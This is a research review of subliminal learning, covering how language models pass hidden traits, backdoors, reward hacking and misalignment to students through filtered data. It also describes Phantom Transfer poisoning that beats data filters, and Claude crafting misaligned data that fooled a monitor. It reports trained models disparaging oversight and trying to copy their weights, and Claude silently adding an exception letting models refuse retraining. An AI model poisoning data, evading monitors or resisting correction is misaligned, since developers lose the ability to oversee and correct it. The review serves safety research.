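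Nvidia's Nemotron, a model from a different family, did not learn the task from the same data and stayed below 10%. It was capable of learning the task, since direct training raised it to 81%.

Another task tested whether a student could acquire a skill it did not have. The researchers filled a small neural network with random numbers, so that it turned any four input numbers into four output numbers by an arbitrary rule that no model could have seen in its earlier training. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn the rule, and its predictions then accounted for 92% of the variation in the outputs. A student trained on the teacher's word lists and everyday answers, with all digits removed, accounted for 38%. The best straight-line formula accounts for 27%, so the student had learned some of the rule's more complicated structure.

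This worked only when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next words. A student trained on only the finished text learned to answer with four numbers but did no better than always giving the average.

Dubiński and colleagues also transferred a backdoor. They taught a smaller Qwen model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then trained students on its number sequences. The sequences contained no names or French, so searching them for the cue or the planted behaviour would have found nothing. Yet the students answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with a female name and to none with a male name. However, the researchers had kept only the half of the sequences most characteristic of the teacher, a selection that would not happen by accident. A student trained on finished text instead of the teacher's probabilities reached 17%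 at best, and that took 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000.

The last trait was *reward hacking*, which means passing an automatic check by cheating instead of doing the task. In the test, a model plays chess against a program that it can beat only by tampering with the game, for example by overwriting the pieces' positions. The researchers added a fixed pattern to the teacher's internal activity that made it cheat in almost every game. Students trained on this teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58% of games. The original model tried to cheat in 11%, and students whose teachers had a random pattern or no added pattern did so in at most 7%.

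No student matched its teacher, and the results depended heavily on technical choices. Several of the strongest results came from adjusting only one type of component inside the model, which Dubiński and colleagues say is not normal practice. They present the work as proof that such transfer can happen and do not estimate how often it happens in commercial training.

### Pictures, and a teacher that writes nothing

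The effect also occurs in models that take both pictures and words as input, as *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) shows. A teacher was trained to choose pandas over other animals. It then counted coloured shapes in simple images and wrote eight numbers from a range set by the count. With three or four shapes, for instance, every number had to lie between 25 and 49. A student trained on these answers later picked the panda from six animal pictures 40% of the time, compared with 31% for a student whose teacher had no preference.

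That was the largest gap in the main results. It shrank to less than two points when the teacher drew its numbers at random according to their probabilities instead of always writing the most likely one. Preferences for features of faces, such as beards or hats, shifted by one to four points in the test reported in most detail, and most of those differences could have been chance.

Another way to train a student is *on-policy distillation*. The student writes its own answers, and the teacher supplies only the probability it assigns to each word in them. Training then moves the student towards the words the teacher rates as more likely. The training data contains no text written by the teacher, so there is none for a filter to remove.

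Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that student models pick up their teacher's misalignment even when trained on harmless requests or filtered answers. They fine-tuned copies of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to respond harmfully in one narrow area, such as medical advice. These teachers gave misaligned but coherent answers to 83% of test questions on average, compared with 7% for the original model. The rate was 67% for students trained by on-policy distillation on harmless requests, and 58% for students trained in the usual way, on filtered answers from the same teachers.

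The researchers also tried removing all of the student's misaligned answers so that they could not affect training. This discarded 15 to 20% of the answers and did not change the outcome.

The choice of requests mattered much more. When the students practised on mathematics problems, on-policy distillation raised their misalignment only to about 25%, even with six times as many examples. Answers to requests for advice can be subtly worse, and the teacher's scores can favour those answers, but mathematics problems offer very little opportunity for this. The 67% figure therefore comes from data more closely related to the trait than lists of numbers are.

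Askin and colleagues also reversed the process by training misaligned students with an aligned teacher on the same ordinary requests. The students returned to nearly the original model's behaviour. Developers can therefore undo this kind of damage if they notice it and still have a trustworthy teacher. The students had extensive safety training before the researchers misaligned them, which may have made them easier to restore.

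### What the training text says about AI

A model can also learn how AIs behave by reading about them. Its training text includes news reports, safety research and science fiction, much of which describes AIs that deceive people or seize power. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether such text makes a model more likely to behave that way.

The researchers compared four language models, each with 6.9 billion weights and trained on about 550 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words). One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, they removed documents that discussed AI or hostile non-human minds, which made up about 9% of the main collection. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, including mock research papers, news articles and stories. These documents showed AIs behaving badly when the stakes were high for one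 model, and behaving well for the other.

The test put each model in the position of an AI assistant choosing between two actions. In one scenario, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the assistant's own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training. The invented documents covered the scenarios in the first results column but not those in the second.

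| Training text | Scenarios covered by the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would score 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% may reflect the lack of any clear preference as much as a lesson learned from science fiction. The rise to 51% is small and did not carry over to the other scenarios. The fall to 9% carried over, and is much too large to explain by a lack of clear preference. Adding good examples also worked better than removing bad ones, perhaps because the invented documents often showed an AI considering the harmful option and explaining why it chose otherwise.

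Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, including safety examples. The good influence of reading about well-behaved AIs lasted through this training. With an added instruction to be helpful and harmless, the model that had read about them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

In this version of the experiment, the bad influence did not last. The model trained on documents about misaligned AIs ended up better behaved than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. They did find lasting harm in some versions that received the bad documents late in training. Adding the good documents only in the last 1% of training gave most of their benefit.

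Each version took about 20,000 hours of computing on high-end chips, so the researchers trained only one model of each kind and could not measure how much the results vary by chance. The models were also far weaker than current commercial ones, and they were tested on choosing between two written options rather than on acting.

### Inertia between generations

Forethought argues more broadly from findings like these that a model's behaviour will tend to carry over to its successors unless somebody deliberately changes it. In Forethought's view, even output selected for correct answers can carry values, because a model trained to give a certain answer also learns to be the kind of character who would give it. A biographer can learn things about a person that the person's letters never state, and a new model may train on far more text from its predecessor than any biographer could read.

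Filtering the training data does not necessarily prevent a teacher model from passing traits to a student model. Forethought points to experiments in which a teacher's positive sentiment about a subject passed to the student even though the models filtering the data had been told which subject to screen for.

An earlier model could also influence a later one through what people write about AI. If general talk about "AIs" can shape a model, the enormous amount of writing about Claude or ChatGPT might shape a model with the same name, perhaps more strongly. Forethought accepts that post-training may remove most of this influence.

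Human choices add to the inertia. A company has to get many people to agree before it rewrites the document describing how its models should behave, and customers build software that relies on the old behaviour. Managers under pressure might hold each new model to its predecessor's standards just because that seems safe.

Askin and colleagues used an aligned teacher to reverse a fairly general misalignment, which is some evidence against Forethought's view that general attitudes are harder to retrain than narrow, easily noticed habits. But the researchers knew what was wrong, had a test for it and were undoing a recent change. A company whose models have inherited an attitude over several generations may have none of these advantages.

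### How closely the experiments match the question

In all of these experiments, the receiver was a model in training that had no warning and no way to refuse an example. The experiments therefore test whether its developers could have protected it, mostly by filtering, rather than whether a model can defend itself.

| Study | Which model was more capable? | Which was older? | Did anyone intend the influence? |
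|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and colleagues | Neither; both came from the same model, or from comparable ones | The teacher, only because it wrote the data first | No; the teacher had no instruction to pass anything on |
| Dubiński and colleagues | The teacher, on the two skills; otherwise neither | The teacher, in the same sense | No, though the researchers chose the most telling data for the backdoor |
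| Hatami and colleagues | Neither | The teacher, in the same sense | No |
| Askin and colleagues | Neither | The teacher, in the same sense | No |
| Tice and colleagues | The models that wrote the documents | The models that wrote the documents | Yes, by the researchers |

The study by Tice and colleagues comes closest to the case of a later model that is weaker than the earlier ones. Existing models such as GPT-5 Mini wrote the invented documents, and the new model trained on them was much less capable. The study shows that text by stronger models can shape a weaker model's behaviour, but because the stronger models were following the researchers' instructions, it doesn't show that they passed on traits of their own.

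The owl study has the opposite gap. It shows traits passing from one model to another without any intention, but the models were equally capable and the traits were mostly simple preferences, a limitation the researchers acknowledge, according to Nature Asia. A model with fewer weights than its teacher cannot start from the same weights, and in these experiments a different starting point usually blocked the transfer. A small model trained on a large one's output may therefore be safer from this particular effect than a newer model of the same family and size. How much safer depends on how closely two models have to match for traits to transfer.

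## Why hidden traits transfer, and between which models

Cloud and colleagues supported their experiments with a theorem about models that start from the same weights. The theorem doesn't cover models with different starting weights, but Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that hidden traits sometimes transfer between those too, even when the models differ in size, design and training text.

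### The theorem

Let θ₀ be the list of weights that the teacher and the student both start from. The teacher takes one small training step, *t*, to reduce some measure of error, *L*, such as how badly it predicts the sentence "My favorite animal is the owl". The step is a list of changes, one for each weight. The student also takes one small step from θ₀, *s*, that brings its outputs closer to the teacher's. The inputs can be anything, including requests for random numbers.

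For small enough steps, the theorem guarantees that

*s* · *t* ≥ 0, and that *L*(θ₀ + *s*) < *L*(θ₀) unless *s* · *t* = 0.

To calculate *s* · *t*, we multiply the two changes to each weight and add up the results. The total is positive when the steps point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. So the student cannot move away from the teacher, and unless the steps are exactly at right angles, the student gets better at the task the teacher was trained on.

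The proof is short if the student trains to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let *J* be a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. The teacher's step *t* changes its outputs by about *Jt*. The student's step is then *s* = α*J*ᵀ*Jt*, where α is the step size and *J*ᵀ is *J* with its rows and columns swapped. So *s* · *t* equals α times the sum of the squared entries of *Jt*, which cannot be negative.

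### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has only two weights, *a* and *b*, which both start at 0. Its owl score is 3*a* + *b*, and its number score is *a* + 2*b*.

1. The teacher trains to raise its owl score. Each unit of *a* adds 3 to the score and each unit of *b* adds 1, so a step of size 0.1 moves the weights to (0.3, 0.1). The owl score is now 1.0.
2. The same step raises the teacher's number score from 0 to 0.5, although nobody trained it to do so.
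3. The student starts at (0, 0) and trains only to match that number score. It is 0.5 too low, so a step of size 0.1 moves its weights by 0.1 × 0.5 × (1, 2), to (0.05, 0.10).
4. The student's owl score is now 3 × 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.25.

Here *s* · *t* = 0.05 × 0.3 + 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.025, which is positive, as the theorem requires.

The result would be the same if liking owls lowered the number score instead. With a number score of −*a* − 2*b*, the teacher's score would be −0.5, and the student would have to make the same changes to match it. The link between owls and numbers acts once when the teacher produces its output and again when the student learns from it, so its sign cancels.

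The trait transfers only if the number score and the owl score are linked in the same way in both models. Suppose another student has the same owl score but a number score of *a* − 4*b*. Training it to move its number score towards 0.5 changes its weights to (0.05, −0.20), and its owl score falls to −0.05. In a real network, the effect of each weight depends on the others, so the two scores may be linked differently in models with different starting weights.

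### From one step to many

The owl experiment does not meet the theorem's conditions. Cloud and colleagues acknowledged to forum readers that the theorem covers a single training step on exact probabilities and unfiltered outputs, whereas their language models took many steps on filtered text. One reader objected that the guarantee is weak, because a student moving at right angles to the teacher would satisfy it without picking up any trait. Cloud and colleagues replied that they would not have predicted their results from the theorem alone. They still found it informative because it rules out a plausible-sounding possibility, that a student meeting its conditions could end up less like its teacher on other inputs. When they asked OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 whether this could happen, both wrongly said yes.

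*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) examined what happens over many training steps in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student had the same starting weights and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student then recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

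The student's steps pointed only slightly towards better digit recognition. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average alignment was 0.0075, and it was positive on 78% of steps. But this small, persistent bias produced the whole effect. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step in that direction, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the meaningless outputs as well as before. A developer could use the same method as a defence, but only after identifying the trait and finding a way to measure it. Keeping the student close to its original behaviour early in training requires no such knowledge, but it lowered accuracy only to 49%.

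Training the teacher more does not always increase transfer. According to *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026), moving the teacher further from the shared starting point makes its signal clearer at first, but can later reduce the share of the change that a student can recover.

Even in this simple setting, researchers disagree about how closely the two networks must match. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) concludes from analysis and experiments on digits that shared starting weights are strictly necessary. *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) argues that the starting weights need not match closely as long as the networks have compatible output layers, which turn their internal features into answers.

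### What the student learns from the numbers

The theorem doesn't identify what in a list of numbers makes a language model like owls. *It's Owl in the Numbers* (Zur, Loftus and colleagues, 2025) proposes that particular numbers are responsible. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, but its internal description of a text has only a few thousand dimensions. Some unrelated tokens must therefore share part of their representation, so making one more likely also makes the other more likely. The paper calls these *entangled tokens*. If "owl" and "087" are entangled, a teacher that likes owls would write "087" slightly more often, and a student that learned to write "087" would become more likely to say "owl".

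They tested this without any training, by telling Qwen2.5-7B that it loved a certain number. When the number was 23, the probability that the model named the cat as its favourite animal rose from 1% to 90%. Teachers that liked an animal also usually included the numbers linked to it more often in their lists. But unlikely tokens explain only part of the transfer. When the researchers stopped a teacher from writing any token with a probability below 5%, the success rate of transfer was still about 28%, down from 60%.

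Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues tested the idea more directly in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), they found that the trait still transferred when students trained only on tokens not entangled with it. They traced the signal to *divergence tokens*, the places in a list where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. When they excluded these places from training, the trait no longer transferred. That result shows which parts of the data matter, but not how they make the student prefer owls.

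Blank and colleagues offer an explanation of that step. As a model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. A *steering vector* is a fixed list that researchers add to the activations to push the model towards some behaviour. Blank and colleagues measured the average change in a model's activations when its instructions included a love of cats, and called this the teacher's vector. They then measured the average change in the student's activations after training on the teacher's numbers. The two changes pointed in increasingly similar directions as training went on.

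Interventions on both models suggest that the vector causes the effect:

- When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, almost nothing transferred, even though the teacher still had its instructions about cats.
- When they added the vector to a model without those instructions, its numbers did pass on the preference.
- When they undid the matching change in a trained student, more than half of its preference disappeared.

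The vector also helps predict which preferences will transfer. Among 16 animals, preferences tended to transfer better when their vectors had a stronger effect on the original model. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect, and those preferences did not transfer.

This could explain why transfer is harder between different models. Adding the same vector changes what a model writes about cats and also, in a less meaningful way, which numbers it writes. The effect on numbers depends on the model's particular weights. When Blank and colleagues added the vector for a trait to OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, OLMo became worse at predicting numbers that Qwen wrote when it had the same trait.

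*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general mechanism, *log-linearity*. Under log-linearity, the logarithm of the probability a model gives to an answer is roughly a sum of products, each of one feature of the prompt and one feature of the answer. Many examples that each lean slightly towards a trait can then add up to a large change in the model, even if none of them mentions the trait.

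Their method selects existing data instead of generating it. It starts with pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, the kind of data developers use to teach a model which answers to prefer. It then scores each pair by how much an instruction such as "you love owls" strengthens the model's preference for the marked answer. If the model rates that answer twice as likely as the other without the instruction and three times as likely with it, the score is log 3 − log 2, or about 0.41. The researchers adjust the scores for length and keep the highest-scoring pairs.

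*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms that training on pairs selected this way strengthens the chosen trait, and notes that the effect carries over to different student models. Ordinary sentences probably have more similar associations across models than random numbers do. The *Phantom Transfer* experiments also passed preferences between model families through ordinary text.

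These explanations are partly compatible, since a student could learn a steering vector from the signal in divergence tokens. The steering-vector explanation has the most direct evidence, because the researchers could add or remove the vector and watch the preference change. But that evidence comes mainly from students that were copies of their teachers.

### Whether the effect depends on a shortcut in training

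Most of these experiments used *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning. It keeps the original weights fixed and adds a correction to each table of weights. The correction is the product of two much thinner tables, whose width is called the *rank*. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts nearly 17 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts about 65,000.

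Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that this shortcut causes the effect. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, transfer rose with the rank and then fell. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and preferences for eagles, owls and wolves at rank 64. A preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank, and full fine-tuning transferred none of these preferences.

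The effect also depended on the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Nief and colleagues trained students on numbers from a teacher that liked wolves, with a system prompt that read "You are ChatGPT, created by OpenAI." When tested with the same prompt, the student that showed the effect most strongly named wolves in 98% of its answers, compared with only 1% under Qwen's usual prompt. Because the preference depended on one phrase, it worked much like a backdoor.

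Blank and colleagues also found that traits transferred only with low-rank training. In their experiments, transfer also required an adaptive training method such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. Plain gradient descent, the simplest method, uses one step size for all weights, and it failed because a few very large changes drowned out the small, consistent ones that carried the trait.

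Tang and colleagues found exceptions to both conditions. They tested a wide range of step sizes on Pythia-160M, a research model with 160 million weights. With low-rank training, plain gradient descent transferred preferences for dogs and lions at least as well as an adaptive method did, but its best step size was several hundred times larger. Full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent also worked, though less well, especially for lions. Full fine-tuning with the adaptive method failed at all eight step sizes tested.

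The effect is fragile, though calling it an artefact goes too far. In these tests, settings that produced strong transfer also made students noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. One student did no better than a program that uses only word frequencies, and a developer would be unlikely to release such a model.

In practice, the amount of data may matter more than the method. Tang and colleagues cite a result by Lawrence Feng, who found no transfer from full fine-tuning on 10,000 examples but found it with far more data. Companies can train on far more than 10,000 examples, so the lack of transfer in small experiments is only limited reassurance.

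### Transfer between unrelated models

To find out what two models must have in common, Tang and colleagues used families of research models whose training histories they could compare. Some Pythia models have the same starting weights but read their training text in a different order. Others had supposedly started from different weights, but the researchers found that these models' weights had been replaced by the original model's after the first training step, so they trained new ones. They also used one-billion-weight versions of OLMo trained on different collections of text.

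These were base models, which complete text instead of answering questions. The researchers measured a preference as the probability a model gave to an animal's name after phrases such as "My favorite animal is the". Each student had a control trained the same way, but on numbers from a model with no added preference. The table shows how many students ended up with a higher probability than every control for that pair of models, and how large the rise was among those students.

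| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: same starting weights, different order of text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: different starting weights, same order of text | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: same starting weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
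| OLMo: different starting weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer happened more often than chance would explain in every row, but it was usually much weaker between different models. Small differences between rows mean little because the rows cover different mixes of animals. Sharing starting weights clearly helped among the Pythia models but made no detectable difference among the OLMo models. These results are consistent with the theorem, which gives a condition under which transfer should happen but does not rule it out under other conditions.

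Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a teacher's lists, then made new lists by drawing every number at random with those frequencies. The new lists had no meaningful order and no connection to the request, but they still produced 40 to 92% of the original effect when the student was a copy of the teacher's Pythia model, and 5 to 36% for OLMo. When other researchers shuffled a teacher's numbers in larger models, including GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen, most of the effect disappeared. The signal may therefore be cruder in very small models, and they may be a poor guide to larger ones.

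### Learning from probabilities

The results were quite different in on-policy distillation, in which the student wrote the text and learned from the teacher's probability for every possible next word. The teachers had learned to like bears or other animals from thousands of invented documents that mentioned the preference in passing. In tests with ten versions of Pythia-160M, every student developed a stronger preference than its control, and copies of the teacher had no advantage over other models.

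This kind of transfer also worked between models of different sizes and families. The liking for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 pairs, the student picked up more of it from the unrelated teacher than from one built on the student's own base model.

However, the trait was less hidden than in the number experiments. The training text did not mention bears, because a filter removed any passage that did, about a quarter of what the students wrote. But the teacher still assigned a probability to "bear", and the student could learn from it directly. The researchers tested this in a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely words at each point. When they also excluded 43 animal words from training, the effect fell sharply. Almost none of the trait then passed from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M, although some still passed between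 copies of the same model.

Much of the transfer between different models may therefore be ordinary learning from information that a text filter doesn't check. A developer who knew which trait to look for could exclude the relevant words from the probabilities too. But it would be hard to decide which words are relevant to a broad trait such as dishonesty.

### Sending and receiving

Transfer also depends on which model is the teacher. Tang and colleagues made teachers and students from 13 checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in its pretraining, and tried every combination. Models got better with pretraining both at passing on a preference through numbers and at picking one up, but the two abilities didn't improve at the same time. One checkpoint of Pythia-160M, for example, was a fairly effective teacher but a poor student.

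The product of two scores, one for the teacher's checkpoint and one for the student's, explained most of the variation in the results. With a small correction for checkpoints close together in training, this formula explained 95 to 98% of the variation among the Pythia models.

The order was clearer in on-policy distillation. Models became able to pass on a preference between 1,000 and 2,000 steps of pretraining, and to acquire one between 2,000 and 4,000. A teacher from step 2,000 could influence students from much later in training, but later teachers had almost no effect on a student from step 2,000, even though those teachers had a stronger preference.

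A teacher's stated preference therefore doesn't fully predict what it will pass on, because how it acquired the preference also matters. Teachers trained on documents that mentioned the popularity of bears at the beginning showed about as strong a preference for bears as teachers whose documents mentioned it at the end, but passed on considerably less of that preference.

### Large teachers and small students

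Pairs with a large teacher and a small student most closely resemble a stronger earlier system and a weaker later one. Tang and colleagues used on-policy distillation between Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion weights, in every combination. Pythia-160M passed on a preference for bears to each of the larger models about as well as to a copy of itself. But as a student, it picked up little from Pythia-410M and barely any from teachers with a billion weights or more.

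This suggests that a very small student may pick up hidden traits poorly, which would give some weak later systems accidental protection. But that protection seems to fade quickly as models grow. Pythia-410M picked up the preference from larger models, though less than it passed to the two largest. Among models with a billion weights or more, transfer was not consistently stronger from larger to smaller models or the reverse. Many small commercial models are at least that large.

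The pattern also depends on the training method. When students trained on lists of numbers, average transfer between Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M was about the same in both directions. Transfer was stronger from the larger model to the smaller one when measured against the student's original preference, so size alone doesn't determine which model influences the other.

These experiments cannot settle the question for real successors. Misalignment affects behaviour in many more situations than a liking for bears or dogs does, and a small model might acquire it more or less easily. Post-training, which these models did not have, could weaken an inherited trait or make it easier to express. The larger teachers were more capable in general, but their extra ability played no part in the influence. The researchers gave large and small teachers a preference in the same way, and no teacher was trying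 to pass it on.

A more relevant experiment would start with a large, fully trained assistant that has a broad unwanted trait. Researchers would train a small, unrelated model on the assistant's filtered work, then measure how much of the trait and how much of the useful skills it acquired. They would need both measurements because a model that picks up little of the trait may have learned little of anything.

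## Experiments with data written to change the next model

The owl experiments used filtered data but were not designed to beat a defender. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack meant to do that. The researchers had a model write slanted training data, then tested whether a developer who knew exactly how the attack worked could clean it.

### A preference hidden in short answers

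The researchers imagined a company that fine-tunes an assistant to give shorter answers, using data that an attacker has tampered with. To make the data, they had a teacher model, either Google's Gemma-3-12B or OpenAI's GPT-4.1, give the briefest possible answers to requests from Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 general requests. They also told the teacher to write with a positive attitude towards one of four targets: Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. They then deleted every answer in which a list of word patterns or another language model detected a trace of the target.

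What remained looks harmless. In the pro-British data, for example, the teacher's whole explanation of an API is "A software intermediary."

The students were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B. After fine-tuning each one, the researchers asked it, in 50 different wordings, to name its favourite person, religion or country. Students trained on short answers without the slant almost never named the target. Students trained on the slanted answers usually named it much more often, even when the teacher came from another company. However, GPT-4.1 could not produce effective pro-Stalin data. Draganov and colleagues suggest that a well-aligned model may refuse to play a Stalin enthusiast even when instructed to.

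Number lists rarely carried a trait between unrelated models, so ordinary text seems to transfer traits in a different way. Draganov and colleagues suggest that all language models learn similar associations from human writing, and that a fondness for Britain subtly affects wording in ways that any of them can pick up. Consistent with this, open-ended requests, which leave the teacher more choice of words, transferred the teacher's preference better. A Gemma student trained on answers to 5,000 very open-ended requests named Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than 20% for 5,000 moderately open-ended ones.

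The strength of the effect is hard to predict. After training on data from Gemma-3-12B, the preference for Reagan reached 96% in Qwen3-14B but only 6% in Gemma-4-12B, a newer model from the teacher's own family. The preference for Catholicism was stronger in Gemma-4-12B (38%) than in Qwen3-14B (12%).

The researchers also tried to produce the data with steering vectors, which explain much of the transfer through number lists. The resulting answers openly favoured the target and were not filtered, but they usually changed the students less than the subtle answers did. Draganov and colleagues call this result confusing. It suggests that the steering-vector explanation may not extend to ordinary text.

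### Filters that knew about the attack

Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences that work on the data alone. The main comparison included a filter that looked for words that were unusually common in the suspect data, and another that asked a language model to pick out suspicious answers. Each filter had an ordinary version and an "oracle" version with help that no real defender would have. The oracle language model, for instance, was told the target, the method and which model had written the data.

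No filter caught more than 6% of the poisoned answers. The two ordinary versions flagged 4% and 8% of a clean data set, so a flag was almost no evidence that an answer was poisoned. Both ordinary versions caught every example of an older attack that marks its data with an odd word, so poor filters don't fully explain the result. Filters are still worth using because they take few resources to run and stop careless attacks.

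Rewording every answer with another model worked better than filtering. The table shows how often two students named the target after training on Gemma's data. For the "original wording" columns, the researchers removed a random tenth of the answers from the data, as a baseline for the filters.

| Target | GPT-4.1, original wording | GPT-4.1, reworded | GPT-4.1 Mini, original wording | GPT-4.1 Mini, reworded |
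|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 44% | 66% | 32% |
| Reagan | 80% | 60% | 78% | 24% |
| Stalin | 33% | 8% | 59% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 44% | 36% | 52% |

In GPT-4.1, most of the effect remained after rewording for every target except Stalin. In GPT-4.1 Mini, the full effect remained only for the United Kingdom, and the preference for Reagan fell by more than two thirds. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, which understates how much rewording helps as a partial defence, but a developer who used it would still end up with a biased model. Small differences in the table may be due to chance because each figure comes from only about 50 questions.

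The researchers also trained a small model to recognise poisoned answers, using real examples from all four attacks. It identified which of five possible sources an answer came from about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. After the small model filtered the data, GPT-4.1 Mini no longer named Stalin but still named the other three targets in 34 to 56% of its answers.

Nobody formally tested human readers, which leaves a gap in the evidence. The data also consisted entirely of very short answers, which would suit only some products.

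### Stronger and weaker students

When Gemma-3-12B taught GPT-4.1, a weaker model influenced a stronger one. The experiments in which GPT-4.1 influenced Gemma and OLMo are closer to the case of a weaker later system. In both directions, the slant came from the researchers' instruction rather than from any aims of the teacher's own, and the students had no warning. The experiments did not test the effect of the models' relative age.

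In a further test, GPT-4.1 Mini wrote data favouring each of 30 public figures, and the researchers trained Gemma-3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights on it, using identical settings. The larger models shifted towards more of the figures than the smaller ones did.

This agrees with the finding that the smallest Pythia model picked up little from larger ones. But small size gave only partial protection, since the 4-billion-weight student still shifted towards many of the figures.

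### When an AI designs the data

In *Phantom Transfer*, people devised the attack and the teacher only followed a standing instruction. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had Claude design the attack. They asked it for training examples that would make a small research model misaligned and would also pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses to screen real training data. Claude could practise against the monitor and try again after a failed attempt.

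Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play. Anthropic did not deploy the resulting models, and the monitor is one of several defences it uses.

*Claude Safety Bypass Fooled Anthropic's Monitor Every Time* (Voss, 2026) reports that Claude produced nine data sets and succeeded in every run. The affected models included an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen 3.6 27B. One model described human oversight of AI as a "surveillance device on cognition". Others tried to expand their capabilities or drafted documents exempting themselves from rules, and in a few test cases they tried to copy their own weights.

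This is the training experiment that comes closest to the question. An existing, capable model wrote data to change the values of a less capable one, which had no warning and no way to refuse. The early version of Opus 4.8 is a less clear case, because it may have been about as capable as the model that wrote the data.

Claude also had advantages that a real earlier system might lack, and Balcells Obeso and colleagues describe the contest as "deliberately one-sided". Claude could practise on the monitor, and its data did not have to be useful for anything else. A developer can keep the real monitor away from models that write training data, and can treat a long series of rejected submissions as a warning. These precautions would help less if the monitor were a copy of the model writing the data, because the model could guess what its copy would overlook. Having to make the data useful may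 also be a weak obstacle. According to Voss, Anthropic plans to test data that improves a model's skills and misaligns it at the same time.

The researchers had asked for the data, so the experiment measured ability rather than willingness. There is very little evidence of models doing such things unasked. The forum post *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform* (Lundqvist, 2026) describes using Claude Opus 5.5 to prepare documents that would train a model to accept correction and retraining. Without being asked, Claude added an exception that let a model refuse to make an abhorrent change "with its own hands". The trained model never consented to objectionable retraining in the tests, although the same method worked for other unusual beliefs. When Lundqvist pressed it, Claude acknowledged adding the exception and said that its notes recorded no reason. This is one user's account, and the exception may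 not be why the training failed. But the exception was in plain English in Claude's prompts, and Lundqvist found it only after the experiment had gone wrong.

### Data with side effects that nobody expects

A developer could respond to such cases by reading the data more carefully. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) tests how well that works. The team built an automated search for small data sets that look like ordinary training material but cause an unrelated behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or recommending self-harm. The search found 6,575 of them, covering eight behaviours. Only dozens were known before, and researchers had built most of those by hand or found them by accident.

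The search tested candidate data sets on a model with 1.7 billion weights, but many of them also worked on larger models and on other model families. An attacker can therefore use a weak model to test data meant for a strong one, and so can a developer who wants to try out new data with little compute.

Ye and colleagues then showed machine-learning researchers 64 of the data sets and asked them to predict a behaviour each would cause. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading AI model was right 86% of the time. The best tool for checking suspicious data may therefore be one of the strong existing systems whose influence the developer is worried about. Using a model from a different company would reduce that problem, though two companies' models may miss some of the same things.

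Prediction can also improve filtering. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), researchers had a model forecast what a whole data set would teach, then used the forecast to decide which examples to remove. This often reduced misalignment from real post-training data that had already passed a standard filter. The approach suits data in which no single example looks bad, because the forecast identifies the pattern to look for.

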